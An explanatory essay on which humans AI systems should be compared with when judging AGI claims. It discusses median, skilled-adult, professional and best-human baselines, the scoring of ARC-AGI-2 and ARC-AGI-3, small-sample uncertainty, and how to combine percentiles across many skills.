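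The main advantage of this approach is that it removes the people who score zero, so the median describes someone who can do the task. The main objection is that somebody has to decide who has the skill, and that decision largely determines the standard. In the chess town, a "Competent" program needs a rating of 800 if everyone who knows the rules counts as having the skill, and 1,375 if only regular players do. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* makes the related criticism that the framework offers no way to establish the human benchmarks.

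Evaluators can easily slip back to comparing an AI with the wider population, as Morris and colleagues do when they rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert". That rating should mean that it beats 90% of skilled adults, but they justify it by saying that its images are better than "most people are able to draw". This shows only that DALL-E 2 beats the typical person, who draws badly, so it might still be worse than the median illustrator.

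### Working professionals

Todd gives the best case for comparing AI with professionals: "We don't hire randomly selected humans to do most jobs". How an AI compares with people who know no accounting is irrelevant to whether it could replace an accountant. The main objection is that paid work covers only some of what people can do. Morris and colleagues mention artistic creativity and emotional intelligence as abilities whose economic value may be hard to define.

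Under the definition in OpenAI's charter, an AGI has to be highly autonomous and do better than people at most of the work that has economic value, but the charter doesn't specify which people. Todd takes the definition to mean that for almost any job, you would rather hire the AI than a person. Morris and colleagues match it to their "Exceptional" level, the 99th percentile of skilled adults, a much higher bar than the median professional.

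The "median human" coworker in Sam Altman's definition, reported by International Business Times UK, combines two standards, the median person and the typical person you could hire for a job. Daniel Miessler objects in his newsletter that the median IQ is 100, while a solid programmer, attorney or scientist needs closer to 120. His figure of 120, about the 91st percentile, is a guess. Altman's phrase makes more sense if it refers to the median of the people you could hire for a given job. That standard is close to "Competent" in the framework of Morris and colleagues, and "median human" is a misleading name for it.

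### The best

Some definitions compare AI with the best people in each field. Todd lists several from AI Futures, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario. One of them, "Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI", has to match or beat the leading human experts in nearly every kind of mental work. The best argument for this standard is that a system that meets it could do research no existing team can, so reaching it would probably change the world more than reaching the median would. The main objection is that no human meets it, since nobody is a top expert at everything.

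AI Futures also requires an artificial superintelligence to be ahead of the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional. For skewed skills, this threshold depends heavily on how you measure the gap. Suppose the median professional produces 1 unit and the best produces 10. If the gap is a difference, it is 9 units, and a superintelligence has to produce 28. If the gap is a ratio, it is a factor of 10. Doubling it on a logarithmic scale gives a factor of 100, so a superintelligence has to produce 1,000 units.

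### Is it absurd to exclude most humans?

People who write about AGI disagree about whether a standard that most humans would fail makes sense. Some argue that "able to do anything a human can do on a computer" sounds like ordinary ability but requires genius, because human abilities vary so much. Einstein, for example, could do many things that nearly everyone else can't. They also argue that people are the standard example of general intelligence, so a definition that almost all of them fail must be wrong. They add that "superintelligence" already describes AI that matches the best humans, and that an extreme standard for AGI hides how fast AI is improving.

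One reply is that the things that matter most about humanity come from people whose abilities most humans cannot match. On this view, an AI that solves new problems about as well as a below-average person would not pose the dangers people have long associated with AGI, so calling it AGI would mislead them. The other side answers that the best-known warnings about extinction concern superintelligence, not AI at the level of an ordinary person.

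The absurdity argument works against using the best people to define general intelligence, but it also counts against using the median, which its supporters tend to overlook. If nearly every adult has general intelligence, a definition that requires above-median performance on a task excludes at least half of them, and one that requires it on virtually every task excludes almost everyone. The argument therefore supports a bar well below the median. The reply about what matters for humanity shows only that reaching such a bar may have modest consequences, not that the bar is wrong. Legg allows for both points by using separate names for minimal and full AGI.

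Another reply is that general intelligence shouldn't be judged by a list of tasks, because it is the ability to work out how to do something you don't yet know how to do. If so, a percentile on familiar tasks measures the wrong thing, whichever people the AI is compared with.

### The median person after a month's training

A third proposal would require an AI to do every computer task as well as the median human could after a month's training in it. This partly reflects people's ability to learn, and it deals with tasks that most people have never tried. The median person in the chess town can't play, but a month of lessons might bring them to a rating of, say, 1,000. An AI would then have to outplay 90% of the town as it is now, though it could still lose to most of the regular players. The proposal also covers knowledge that nobody could have in advance, such as a company's internal procedures,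 because a new employee would get time to learn them.

The proposal has to mean the median result after everyone has had the training. You can't pick the median person first and then train them, because 600 people in the town are tied at zero and some would learn much faster than others.

"A month" is vague as well. It could mean 160 hours of full-time lessons or 30 hours at an hour a day, with a good teacher or with a book. Even 160 hours is far too short for some skills. After a month of Georgian, most people would know only the alphabet and some phrases, so a system could match them and still be useless as a translator. A month adds little to skills that adults already use every day, such as reading, so the standard for those is close to the ordinary median. Some supporters would therefore replace the month with "appropriate training", but someone has to decide how much is appropriate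 for each skill, and a few years of training would turn the median person into something like a professional.

It is also unclear how the AI should be prepared. If people have a month of lessons, the AI could perhaps have the same textbook in its prompt, or extra training on thousands of worked examples, and these might give very different results. A usable comparison would have to specify the hours, the teaching and the AI's preparation for each skill. For example, researchers could test whether an AI given a chess textbook plays better than the median adult after 160 hours of lessons with the same textbook, provided they can persuade a random sample of adults to take the lessons.

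## How to measure human performance for the comparison

After choosing which people to compare an AI with, evaluators have to recruit some of them, test them and turn the results into a number. In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) drew up a checklist for this from research on measurement and AI evaluation, and used it to review 115 human baselines. They concluded that the usual methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to measure differences between people and AI reliably.

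*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later audited 101 papers that introduce tests in which an AI answers questions about images. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of people tested. Only the remaining fifth or so reported that number. One paper stated a time limit for its participants, and one gave the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues add that the studies may still have been careful, but readers can't tell from the reports.

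*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, lists details that developers should publish about a human baseline, including the number of participants, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them, what resources they could use, and any differences between their test and the AI's. Developers have to briefly justify summarising the human results with a statistic other than the mean or the one used for the AI. When results are skewed, using the mean needs at least as much justification as using the median.

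### Test conditions and effort

The same people can get very different scores on the same questions depending on how the questions are presented. Kang and colleagues took 960 questions from ten image tests and gave them to people under four conditions. People saw the image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and they saw the question either only after the image or both before and after it. They got 67% right when they glimpsed the image before seeing the question, and 81% when they read the question first and had unlimited time with the image. On one test the gap was 24 points.

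The researchers also ran 20 AI models on these questions. Thirteen beat the people who had only a glimpse, but only six beat the people who knew the question and took their time. Whether the seven models that beat only the first group are "better than humans" depends on the testing conditions, which hardly any of the audited papers mention. The number of answer options matters too. People's scores fell by 16 to 21 points on the questions where the researchers replaced two options with the original two to five.

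One of the ten tests, V\*, is about small details in large images. Its published human score is 98.95%, but people in the new study scored at most 61%, where guessing would give 50%. They saw each image at a fixed size, no more than 6.7 inches wide, so many of the details were probably too small to make out. The scores are only roughly comparable because the new study used a sample of the questions and fewer answer options. Still, an AI that scored 80% would be far below the published human score and far above the new one. Kang and colleagues recommend letting people see the question first and look at the image for as long as they like, because this is closest to how the models work. For tests of fine detail, they also recommend letting people zoom in.

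How hard people try depends partly on how the evaluators pay them. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a set of short puzzle games and describes tests of them with members of the public. Each person got $115–140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they solved. A few rushed through the games and dropped the harder ones to try more of the easy ones, which was reasonable because every solved game earned the same bonus. The foundation left their sessions out of the analysis.

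Exclusions like this can change the mean a lot, because even a few very low scores pull it down. Evaluators should therefore decide before the test whom to exclude, and publish the result with and without those people. Kang and colleagues, for example, included eight attention checks, and none of the participants they kept failed more than two.

### One set of results, several human scores

Even when the conditions are settled, the same results can give several different "human scores". Suppose five people each try five puzzles:

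| | Puzzle 1 | Puzzle 2 | Puzzle 3 | Puzzle 4 | Puzzle 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | solved | solved | solved | solved | – | 80% |
| Person B | solved | solved | – | – | solved | 60% |
| Person C | solved | solved | solved | – | – | 60% |
| Person D | solved | – | – | solved | solved | 60% |
| Person E | solved | solved | – | – | – | 40% |

In a group that attempts five puzzles, the mean and median scores are both 60%, and the best person scores 80%. But at least two people solved each puzzle, so an evaluator could also say that "humans" solve 100% of them. An AI that solved four of the five would beat the average person and tie with the best one, but fall short of "humans", even though nobody in the group solved all five.

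### ARC-AGI-2: the average person and the panel

ARC-AGI-2 is a similar case. In this test, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation gives average human performance as 60%, but its leaderboard shows a "human panel" at 100%.

The 100% figure means that at least two of the roughly nine or ten people who tried each puzzle solved it. The foundation kept only puzzles that met this standard, so the figure had to be 100%. More than 400 people took part, but each saw only a small share of the puzzles. On the puzzles used to score leading AI models, only about half of the people who tried a typical puzzle solved it.

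Requiring two solvers out of nine sets a lenient bar. If each person has an even chance of solving a puzzle, independently of the others, there is a 98% chance that at least two of the nine will solve it. Even a puzzle that only one person in nine can solve has a 26% chance of passing.

The leaderboard's human figure for the previous version, ARC-AGI-1, is 98%, the score of a single person who tried all 100 private puzzles. ARC-AGI-2 is much harder for people, even though its human figure is higher, at 100%. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, people take about 30 seconds on an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds on an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

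AI systems now score between the two human figures for ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry in the 2026 competition scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, using an open-source language model on four graphics processors without internet access. The competition puzzles are not exactly the ones used to measure the human averages, but scores this high are clearly above the average person's.

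For a fair comparison with the panel, an evaluator would have to run the AI nine times and count each puzzle that at least two runs solved. That would raise the AI's score unless the AI failed the same puzzles every time, so the gap between 91.25% and 100% does not show that people are still ahead.

### ARC-AGI-3: the middle person among those who finish

In ARC-AGI-3, the player has to discover the rules and the goal of each game by trying things out. The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who finished it by their number of actions and takes the upper median, which is the middle person or, if there are two in the middle, the slower one. If that person needed h actions and the AI needed a, then

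level score = (h/a)²

An AI that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. The ratio h/a can't count for more than 1.15, so that a lucky shortcut on one level doesn't distort the result. (The paper says that this limits a level score to 115%, but by its formula the limit is 1.15², or 132%.)

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the fifth for 5/15. A player who doesn't finish every level can score at most the combined weight of the levels they finished.

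Suppose the human baselines for five levels are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 actions. An AI needs 10, 25, 30 and 80 actions for the first four levels and never finishes the fifth. Its level scores are 100%, 64%, 100%, 25% and 0%, which gives it 42% for the game. The final score is the average over all games.

People who don't finish a level don't affect its baseline, so the "median human" here is the median of those who succeed. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them solved it completely. Suppose that on some level six people give up and the other four finish in 30, 40, 50 and 90 actions. The baseline is 50. An AI that needs 60 actions gets 69%, which looks worse than human even though the AI did better than seven of the ten people.

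The average person would do badly under this scoring rule. If that level were a whole game, three of the ten people would score 100%, one would score 31% and six would score 0%, for a mean of 33%. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it is referring to the panel of ten, as with ARC-AGI-2, not to a typical person's score.

When the test came out in March 2026, the best of the four leading models listed scored 0.5%. The models were finishing hardly any levels beyond the easy early ones. The foundation stopped an AI once it had used five times the median person's actions on a level, and anyone who finishes a level within that limit gets at least about 4% for it, so the scoring rule can't explain a result that low.

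By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other harness also preserves the model's reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses long histories. People remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so this second harness seems closer to the conditions under which people played. But the standard harness treats models from all companies alike, so it is useful for comparing them.

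The score also depends on how much reasoning the testers allow. With the standard harness, Astra got 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum. Faisal reports that a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since reached 100% with a special setup. The winner of the 2026 competition, whose entrants have to run their systems offline, scored 72.56%.

ARC Prize also reported that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. This doesn't put Astra at the 96th percentile of people, because the figure is a percentage of levels. If Astra always used slightly fewer actions than the median person, it would beat the median on every level but could still be at about the 55th percentile of those who finish. The 96% figure also needs some caution because ARC Prize revised five metrics after publishing its results, according to *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*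 (Constantin, 2026).

### The best attempt at each task

Some evaluators compare an AI with the best human result on each task. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose machine-learning experiments and learn from the results. It recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt at each task was used as the human baseline.

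The experts and the models only described the experiments they wanted. A separate AI wrote and ran the code, so that programming skill would not affect the result. Jaffe and Sherburn then compared how much computing time each side needed to reach the same score. If the best expert reaches a score after 20 hours of computing and a model reaches it after 10, the model's multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it was more efficient than a composite expert with the best human result on every task. This composite may not match any real expert. If three experts attempt the same three tasks, each might score 90 on a different task and 50 on the other two. Each expert would then average about 63, while the composite would average 90.

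The composite also gets better as the evaluators recruit more people. If 24 experts each attempt one of eight tasks, each task gets about three experts. The best of three people picked at random has an even chance of being above the 79th percentile, and the best of ten above the 93rd. The interval for Opus 5.5 does not reflect how much higher the bar would have been with ten experts per task.

Jaffe and Sherburn compared the best human attempt with an average over the model's runs, normally six per task, which favours the humans. They also paid the experts to study the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. If the experts' efficiency follows a lognormal distribution with σ = 1, the best of three experts typically needs less than half as much computing time as the median expert does. A model 2.3 times as efficient as the best of three would be at about the 95th percentile of experts. The value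 of σ is a guess, but the result suggests that Opus 5.5 is well above the median expert on tasks like these.

These tasks had an unusually clear measure of success, and both the experts and the models could check their scores while they worked. When the researchers hid the scoring method from an earlier model, Opus 5.0, on four tasks, its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The comparison is also unequal, because the experts could see the scoring method and nobody knows how much worse they would have done without it.

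### The times of people who succeed

For long tasks, evaluators may want to know how much human work an AI can do in one go. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, rates tasks by how long they take skilled people. In the method it published in 2025, if people had tried a task, its rating was the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeeded. The geometric mean suits skewed data.

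Leaving out people who fail a task makes it look quicker than it is for most people. Suppose five people try a task. Three finish, in 1, 2 and 4 hours, and two give up. The geometric mean of the three times is 2 hours. If the other two would have needed more than 4 hours, the median for all five is 4 hours. An AI that can do "two-hour tasks" like this one can then do tasks that would take the typical member of the group four hours.

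Including the time that people spent before giving up would make this worse. In the ARC-AGI-3 tests, failed attempts lasted a median of 5.9 minutes and successful ones 8.1. People often stop early when they are stuck, so the length of a failed attempt is a poor guide to how long the person would have needed. The simplest remedy is to publish the success rate next to the time, as in "three of five people finished, in a geometric mean of two hours". If more than half of the people finish, an evaluator can also find the median for everyone by treating the failures as longer than any success.

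### The combined forecast of a group

In forecasting, "the human score" is often the score of a group's combined forecast. The website Metaculus, for instance, combines its users' predictions into one forecast for each question. Combined forecasts usually beat the median member of the group, and sometimes every member.

Suppose three people forecast three events, all of which then happen. The first gives them probabilities of 90%, 30% and 60%, the second 60%, 90% and 30%, and the third 30%, 60% and 90%. A common way to score a forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where an event that happens counts as 1 and a lower score is better. Each person's average score is 0.22. The average of their forecasts is 60% for every event, which scores 0.16. An AI with a score of 0.19 would do better than each person but worse than the average of their forecasts.

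On any single question,

squared error of the average forecast = average squared error − variance of the forecasts

where the variance is the square of the standard deviation. In the example it is 0.06, which is the difference between 0.22 and 0.16. The average forecast can't do worse than the members do on average, and it does much better when they disagree a lot. It can still lose to a member who is consistently better than the rest.

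Combining answers helps less when people make the same mistakes. If five people each get 81% of questions right and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong only 5% of the time. In the study of image questions, people who saw the question first and took their time also got 81% right, and around six of them answered each question. But the majority was wrong on at least 71 of the 960 questions, or 7%, even though ties counted as correct. Many of those questions were about small details that most people probably couldn't see.

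An AI that is slightly worse than a combined forecast may still be better than most of the people who contributed to it. But the combined forecast is the right comparison for someone who can look it up for free.

### Nine people and twelve people

Many human scores come from very few people. SimpleBench, a set of over 200 trick questions and everyday reasoning problems, has a human baseline of 83.7% from nine participants. Its website used to say that this was higher than every tested model's score, including Claude Fable's 81.9%, but that claim is now crossed out.

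If the participants are a random sample and their scores roughly follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the mean of nine people is

mean ± 2.31 × standard deviation / √9

or about 0.77 standard deviations either way. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the interval runs from 76% to 91%.

The human average was 1.8 points above Claude Fable's 81.9%. For the interval around the human average to exclude Claude Fable's score, the standard deviation of the nine people's scores would have to be below 2.3 points. Luck alone could produce more spread than that, since the scores of nine equally able people answering 200 equally hard questions each would typically have a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. So the evidence that people were ahead was weak even when the human score was higher than every model's.

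Percentiles are even less certain. If an AI beats five of nine people, the 95% interval for the share of the population it would beat runs from 21% to 86%. If the nine are friends of the researchers, the interval does not account for the error from selecting them that way.

Small samples are harder to interpret when people differ a lot. Mercor, a company that hires professionals to help build AI tests, gave four accounting tasks to 12 licensed accountants. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports that they averaged about 37%, with accuracy ranging from 0% to about 90%. Claude Opus 5 got 100% on all 20 attempts, each in under ten minutes. Most human attempts took between half an hour and three hours.

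A score of 37% doesn't mean that the accountants can do only a third of their job. Mercor's task writers originally designed the tasks to defeat AI models, and one overlooked number could make most of the later answers wrong. Someone who gets each of 20 linked steps right 95% of the time will get all 20 right only 36% of the time. The accountants also had no colleagues to ask and no knowledge of the company from previous months. The task writers had expected low scores, about 30% for a junior accountant and 55% for a mid-level one.

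Opus 5 beat everyone, so for that model it hardly matters which average Mercor uses. The choice matters more for GPT-5, which got about 69% on the same tasks. That is nearly twice the human average but well below the top of the range. How many accountants it beat depends on the scores in between. Suppose, for simplicity, that each accountant has one score. The three invented groups below all have a mean of 37% and a range from 0% to 90%:

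| Scores of the 12 people (%) | Median | 95% interval for the mean | People below 69% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 35, 45, 55, 65, 79, 90 | 30 | 18 to 56 | 10 |
| 0, 30, 32, 33, 34, 35, 36, 37, 38, 39, 40, 90 | 35.5 | 24 to 50 | 11 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 88, 88, 88, 90, 90 | 0 | 8 to 66 | 7 |

In the second group almost everyone is close to the average and GPT-5 beats all but one person. In the third, nobody is anywhere near the average. Most people fail completely, and GPT-5 is worse than everyone who can do the work. An employer would draw opposite conclusions from these two groups, and the mean and range would not reveal which one Mercor had tested. (The intervals for the third group are especially rough, because its scores look nothing like a bell curve.)

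The first group's interval also includes both of the task writers' predictions, 30% and 55%. Scores varied so much that 12 people are too few to show whether the participants performed like junior or mid-level accountants. Their average experience of about five and a half years doesn't make this clear either. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus five percentage points would take about 140 people.

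If an AI beats all 12 people in a random sample of a profession, up to 22% of that profession could still be at least as good as the AI, at the usual 95% confidence level. With a sample of nine, the figure is 28%.

### What to publish

At a minimum, a report should give every person's score and the median with an interval. The scores can be anonymous, and for a dozen people they fit on one line. Readers can then work out the mean, any AI system's percentile and the effect of leaving somebody out. If the report also gives each person's result on each task, readers can work out the panel figure and the best attempt, and see whether one person achieved them. Kang and colleagues plan to release all 35,136 answers from their participants, with the conditions and response times.

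The interval for the median needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. With nine people, it runs from the second lowest score to the second highest, and with 12 people, from the third lowest to the third highest. In both cases it has about a 96% chance of containing the population median, if the people are a random sample. These intervals miss the median only if nearly all the people fall on the same side of it, which is as unlikely as nearly all of a similar number of coin flips landing the same way, because each person has an even chance of being on either side. With 100 people, the interval runs from about the 40th lowest score to the 61st.

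For the first invented group of accountants, the evaluators could write: "Twelve licensed accountants scored 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 35, 45, 55, 65, 79 and 90%. The median was 30%, with a 96% interval from 10% to 65%." They should add a sentence or two on how they found and paid the accountants, how many they excluded, and how the accountants' time limits and tools differed from the AI's.

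## How to compare across many skills at once

Definitions of AGI cover many skills, and hardly anyone is an "average person" in the sense of having median ability at all of them. Although half of people reach the median on any one skill, a system that reaches it on every skill does something few people can.

### Looking for an average man

The best-known evidence comes from body measurements. Daniels (1952), in *The "Average Man"?*, used measurements of 4,063 US Air Force flying personnel from a 1950 survey. He picked ten measurements useful for designing clothes, though people often retell it as a study of cockpits. A man counted as "approximately average" on a measurement if he was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean. For height, which averaged 175.5 cm, the range was roughly 174 to 178 cm. Most of the ranges included 24–31% of the men.

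Daniels applied the ten measurements one after another, each time keeping only the remaining men who were average. Height left 1,055 men, chest circumference 302, sleeve length 143, crotch height 73 and trunk circumference 28. The next four measurements left 12, 6, 3 and 2 men, and the tenth left nobody. Daniels then looked at 100 measurements of one of the last two men, and only 62 were in the middle 40% of the population.

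Body measurements are related, since tall men tend to have long arms, but the relationship was too weak for any of the 4,063 men to be average on all ten. Twenty-eight men were average on the first five, compared with about six if the measurements had been unrelated. Only about one man in 350,000 would then have been average on all ten, so finding none among 4,063 would have been no surprise.

Pettys-Baker, Smith and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise in *A Contemporary Investigation into Anthropometric Dimensions and Applications for Design*, using a slightly wider range of 0.35 standard deviations. Three of 6,068 US military personnel and none of 2,391 civilians were average on all ten measurements.

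These results depend on how narrow the range is. If "average" had meant within one standard deviation of the mean, which covers 68% of a bell curve, at least 2% of Daniels's men should have been average on all ten measurements. AI standards also differ from Daniels's because a system usually meets them by scoring above the median, not by scoring close to it.

### Above the median on ten skills

If ten skills are independent, the share of people above the median on all of them is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. But people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. If every pair of skills has a correlation of 0.5, the share rises to 1 in 11.

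Suppose a person's ability at each of ten skills is the sum of a general part G, which is the same for all ten, and a specific part E, which is different for each. If all these parts are independent and follow the same bell curve centered on zero, any two skills have a correlation of 0.5. The person is above the median on a skill when G + E is positive, which means that G is greater than −E. They are above the median on all ten when G is greater than all ten values of −E. Since the bell curve is symmetric, G and the ten values of −E are eleven independent draws from the same distribution. Each is equally likely to be the largest, so the person has a 1 in 11 chance of being above the median on all ten skills.

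For other correlations there is a general formula, which Rinott and Rotar (2001), in *A remark on quadrant normal probabilities in high dimensions*, study for large numbers of variables. For n skills with the same correlation ρ between every pair, the share above the median on all of them is

∫ Φ(x)ⁿ dΦ(x√a), where a = (1 − ρ)/ρ

| Correlation between every pair of skills | Share of people above the median on all ten |
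|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% (1 in 1,024) |
| 0.2 | 1.8% (1 in 54) |
| 0.3 | 3.6% (1 in 27) |
| 0.4 | 6.1% (1 in 17) |
| 0.5 | 9.1% (1 in 11) |
| 0.6 | 12.8% (1 in 8) |

The calculation assumes that the correlation is the same for every pair of skills and that the skills jointly follow a bell curve, at least after a change of scale. The second assumption still allows scores on each skill to be skewed by any amount, because a change of scale doesn't affect who is above the median. A longer list of skills makes being "above average at everything" rarer, even if nobody's abilities change. At a correlation of 0.5, the share falls to 1 in 21 for twenty skills.

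### How strongly real skills are correlated

*A Meta-Analysis of the Correlations Among Broad Intelligences* (Bryan and Mayer, 2020) combined 60 articles and found an average correlation of 0.52 to 0.66 between broad abilities such as quantitative and spatial reasoning. At those values, about 10–15% of people would be above the median on all of ten such abilities.

Correlations between actual test scores are lower. Niileksela, Hajovsky and colleagues (2026) collected 47,231 correlations between single tests from the manuals of 122 test batteries in *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations*. The average correlation for every pair of abilities was positive, and most averages were 0.3 to 0.5, or higher. Correlations between the eight tests in an online battery ranged from 0.14 to 0.52 among 130,140 people who took it, according to *Reliability and validity of the NeuroCognitive Performance Test, a web-based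 neuropsychological assessment*.

Much of the difference comes from measurement error. A single test score depends partly on luck, which weakens its correlation with other scores. Bryan and Mayer explain in their technical supplement (2020) that the figures of 0.52 to 0.66 are for underlying abilities, with this error removed. These higher figures are appropriate for estimating how many people *are* above the median at everything, and the lower ones for estimating how many would *score* above it on all ten tests.

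There is also more direct evidence on how often people do badly at something. *Cognitive weaknesses or impairments on the NIH toolbox cognition battery* reports that 29.1% of a normative sample of children and adolescents scored at or below the 9th percentile on at least one of five tests. If the tests were independent, the figure would be 38%. The equal-correlation model reproduces the 29.1% if the correlation between tests (ρ) is about 0.4. At that correlation, 1 person in 17 would score above the median on all ten of a set of ten such tests.

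All-rounders are probably even rarer when a list of ten skills includes dealing with people than when it consists entirely of puzzles. *Are People-Centered Intelligences Psychometrically Distinct from Thing-Centered Intelligences?* (Bryan and Mayer, 2021) found an average correlation of 0.74 among abilities that concern things, such as numbers and shapes, but only 0.29 between these and abilities that concern people, such as understanding emotions. Both figures are corrected for measurement error.

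### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed testing AI systems on ten mental faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing things like speech, text and actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these. Each AI system would do the same tasks, under the same conditions, as a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Its profile would show the percentage of those adults it outperforms on each faculty.

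Burnell and colleagues describe three example profiles:

- A system below the sample's median on one or more faculties has "significant cognitive weaknesses" and will probably struggle in at least some real situations.
- A system above the median on all ten will probably do well in many real situations.
- A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample across the whole range.

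If every pair of ten faculties has a correlation of 0.5, ten adults in eleven are below the median on at least one. But a result at the 49th percentile isn't much of a weakness, in a person or a machine. In the same model, half of adults have a worst result below about the 14th percentile, so a system whose worst result is at the 30th percentile is more even than most people.

Burnell and colleagues write that a system with the second profile can match at least 50% of the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but it doesn't mean the system matches half the sample on all ten at once, because the people it beats differ from one faculty to the next. If scores on different faculties had a correlation of 0.5, a system exactly at the median on all ten would beat one person in eleven on every faculty and lose to one in eleven on every faculty. The other nine would be better than the system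 at some faculties and worse at others.

Hardly any human has the third profile. At a correlation of 0.5 between faculties, about 1 person in 100,000 is at or above the 99th percentile on all ten, but about 7% of people would beat a system at exactly the 99th percentile on at least one. The paper's illustration of this profile shows a stricter version, in which the system beats the best person in the sample on every faculty. As with the best human attempts in TasteVal, this standard gets harder to meet as the sample grows. Burnell and colleagues note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

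Measurement error also makes any "all ten" standard harder to meet. Suppose a system's true ability is at the 60th percentile on every faculty, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2 on a scale where people's standard deviation is 1. The system has a 90% chance of scoring above the median on any one faculty, but only a 34% chance of doing so on all ten. Evaluators should therefore report an interval for each faculty and avoid treating one result just below the median as a failure. Good tests of some faculties are also scarce, and Burnell and colleagues see large gaps in the tests available for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

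### One score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks and many co-authors published in October 2025, measures AI against a well-educated adult. It has ten components worth up to 10 points each, and an AI must score the full 100 points to count as AGI.

| Component | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
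| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

In August 2026, the website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed only these two scores, so the much stronger models released since GPT-5 have no official score.

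When a total is below 100, strengths in some skills can offset gaps in others. GPT-5 got no points for storing new long-term memories, but full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing kept its total above 50. A model with full marks on everything except memory storage would score 90, which sounds close to a well-educated adult, even though it would never remember anything from the day before. The offsetting is limited because no component can earn more than 10 points, so a model that proves new theorems gets no more for mathematics than one that can do the mathematics expected of an educated adult.

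A system can score 100 only by getting full marks on all ten components. Strengths can offset gaps in the average score of a system on the way to AGI, but not at the level that counts as AGI. This standard is demanding for people too. If 80% of well-educated adults would get full marks on any given component, and the correlation between components were 0.5, only about 38% of them would get full marks on all ten.

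The total also depends on how the list divides the mind into components. Three of the ten components concern memory, and GPT-5 got 8 of the 30 points for them. If memory were a single component and all eight components had equal weight, GPT-5's total would rise from 57% to 65%. Burnell and colleagues don't average their profiles, but if they did, memory would have less weight because they treat it as one faculty.

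The scores of 57% and 65% are shares of the available points, not percentiles. A system that scores 57% could outperform anywhere from very few to very many adults, depending on how adults would score.

### Four ways to combine the same results

The same AI can look weak or outstanding depending on the method of comparison. Suppose a hypothetical AI outperforms 99%, 98%, 97%, 95%, 90%, 85%, 70%, 55%, 30% and 5% of people on ten different skills. The table compares it with people in a population where each pair of skills has a correlation of 0.5, and each method is applied to the people and the AI alike.

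| Method | The AI's result | Share of people with a lower result |
|---|---|---|
| Total, with each skill measured in standard deviations | 8.7 above the mean | 88% |
| Average of the ten percentiles | 72 | 83% |
| Number of skills above the median | 8 | 73% |
| Minimum (the worst skill) | 5th percentile | 25% |

An AI with an average percentile of 72 has a higher average than 83% of people, not 72%. People's strengths and weaknesses partly cancel out, so their averages are closer together than their results on single skills. In the model, people are equally likely to be above the median on any number of skills from 0 to 10, so an AI that is above the median on eight is above it on more skills than 8 people in 11.

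A machine's worst skill looks much worse when compared with the median person's ability at that skill than when compared with the median person's own worst skill. About a quarter of people are themselves at or below the 5th percentile on at least one of the ten skills.

The total is the only one of the four methods that an extreme strength can dominate. If the AI's best skill went from the 99th percentile to ten standard deviations above the mean, its average percentile would rise by only a tenth of a point, and its minimum and its number of skills above the median would stay the same. But its total would go from the 88th percentile to about the 99th. An AI could easily score that high on a skill like arithmetic speed, where computers are far outside the human range. So anyone who uses a total should cap the score for each skill, as *A Definition of AGI* does.

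A total or average makes sense if strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. The lowest score suits work in which one failure ruins the result, while the number of skills above the median is more useful to someone who can give the AI the tasks it does well and keep the rest. None of these figures can replace the profile, which fits on one line and lets readers apply whichever method they prefer.

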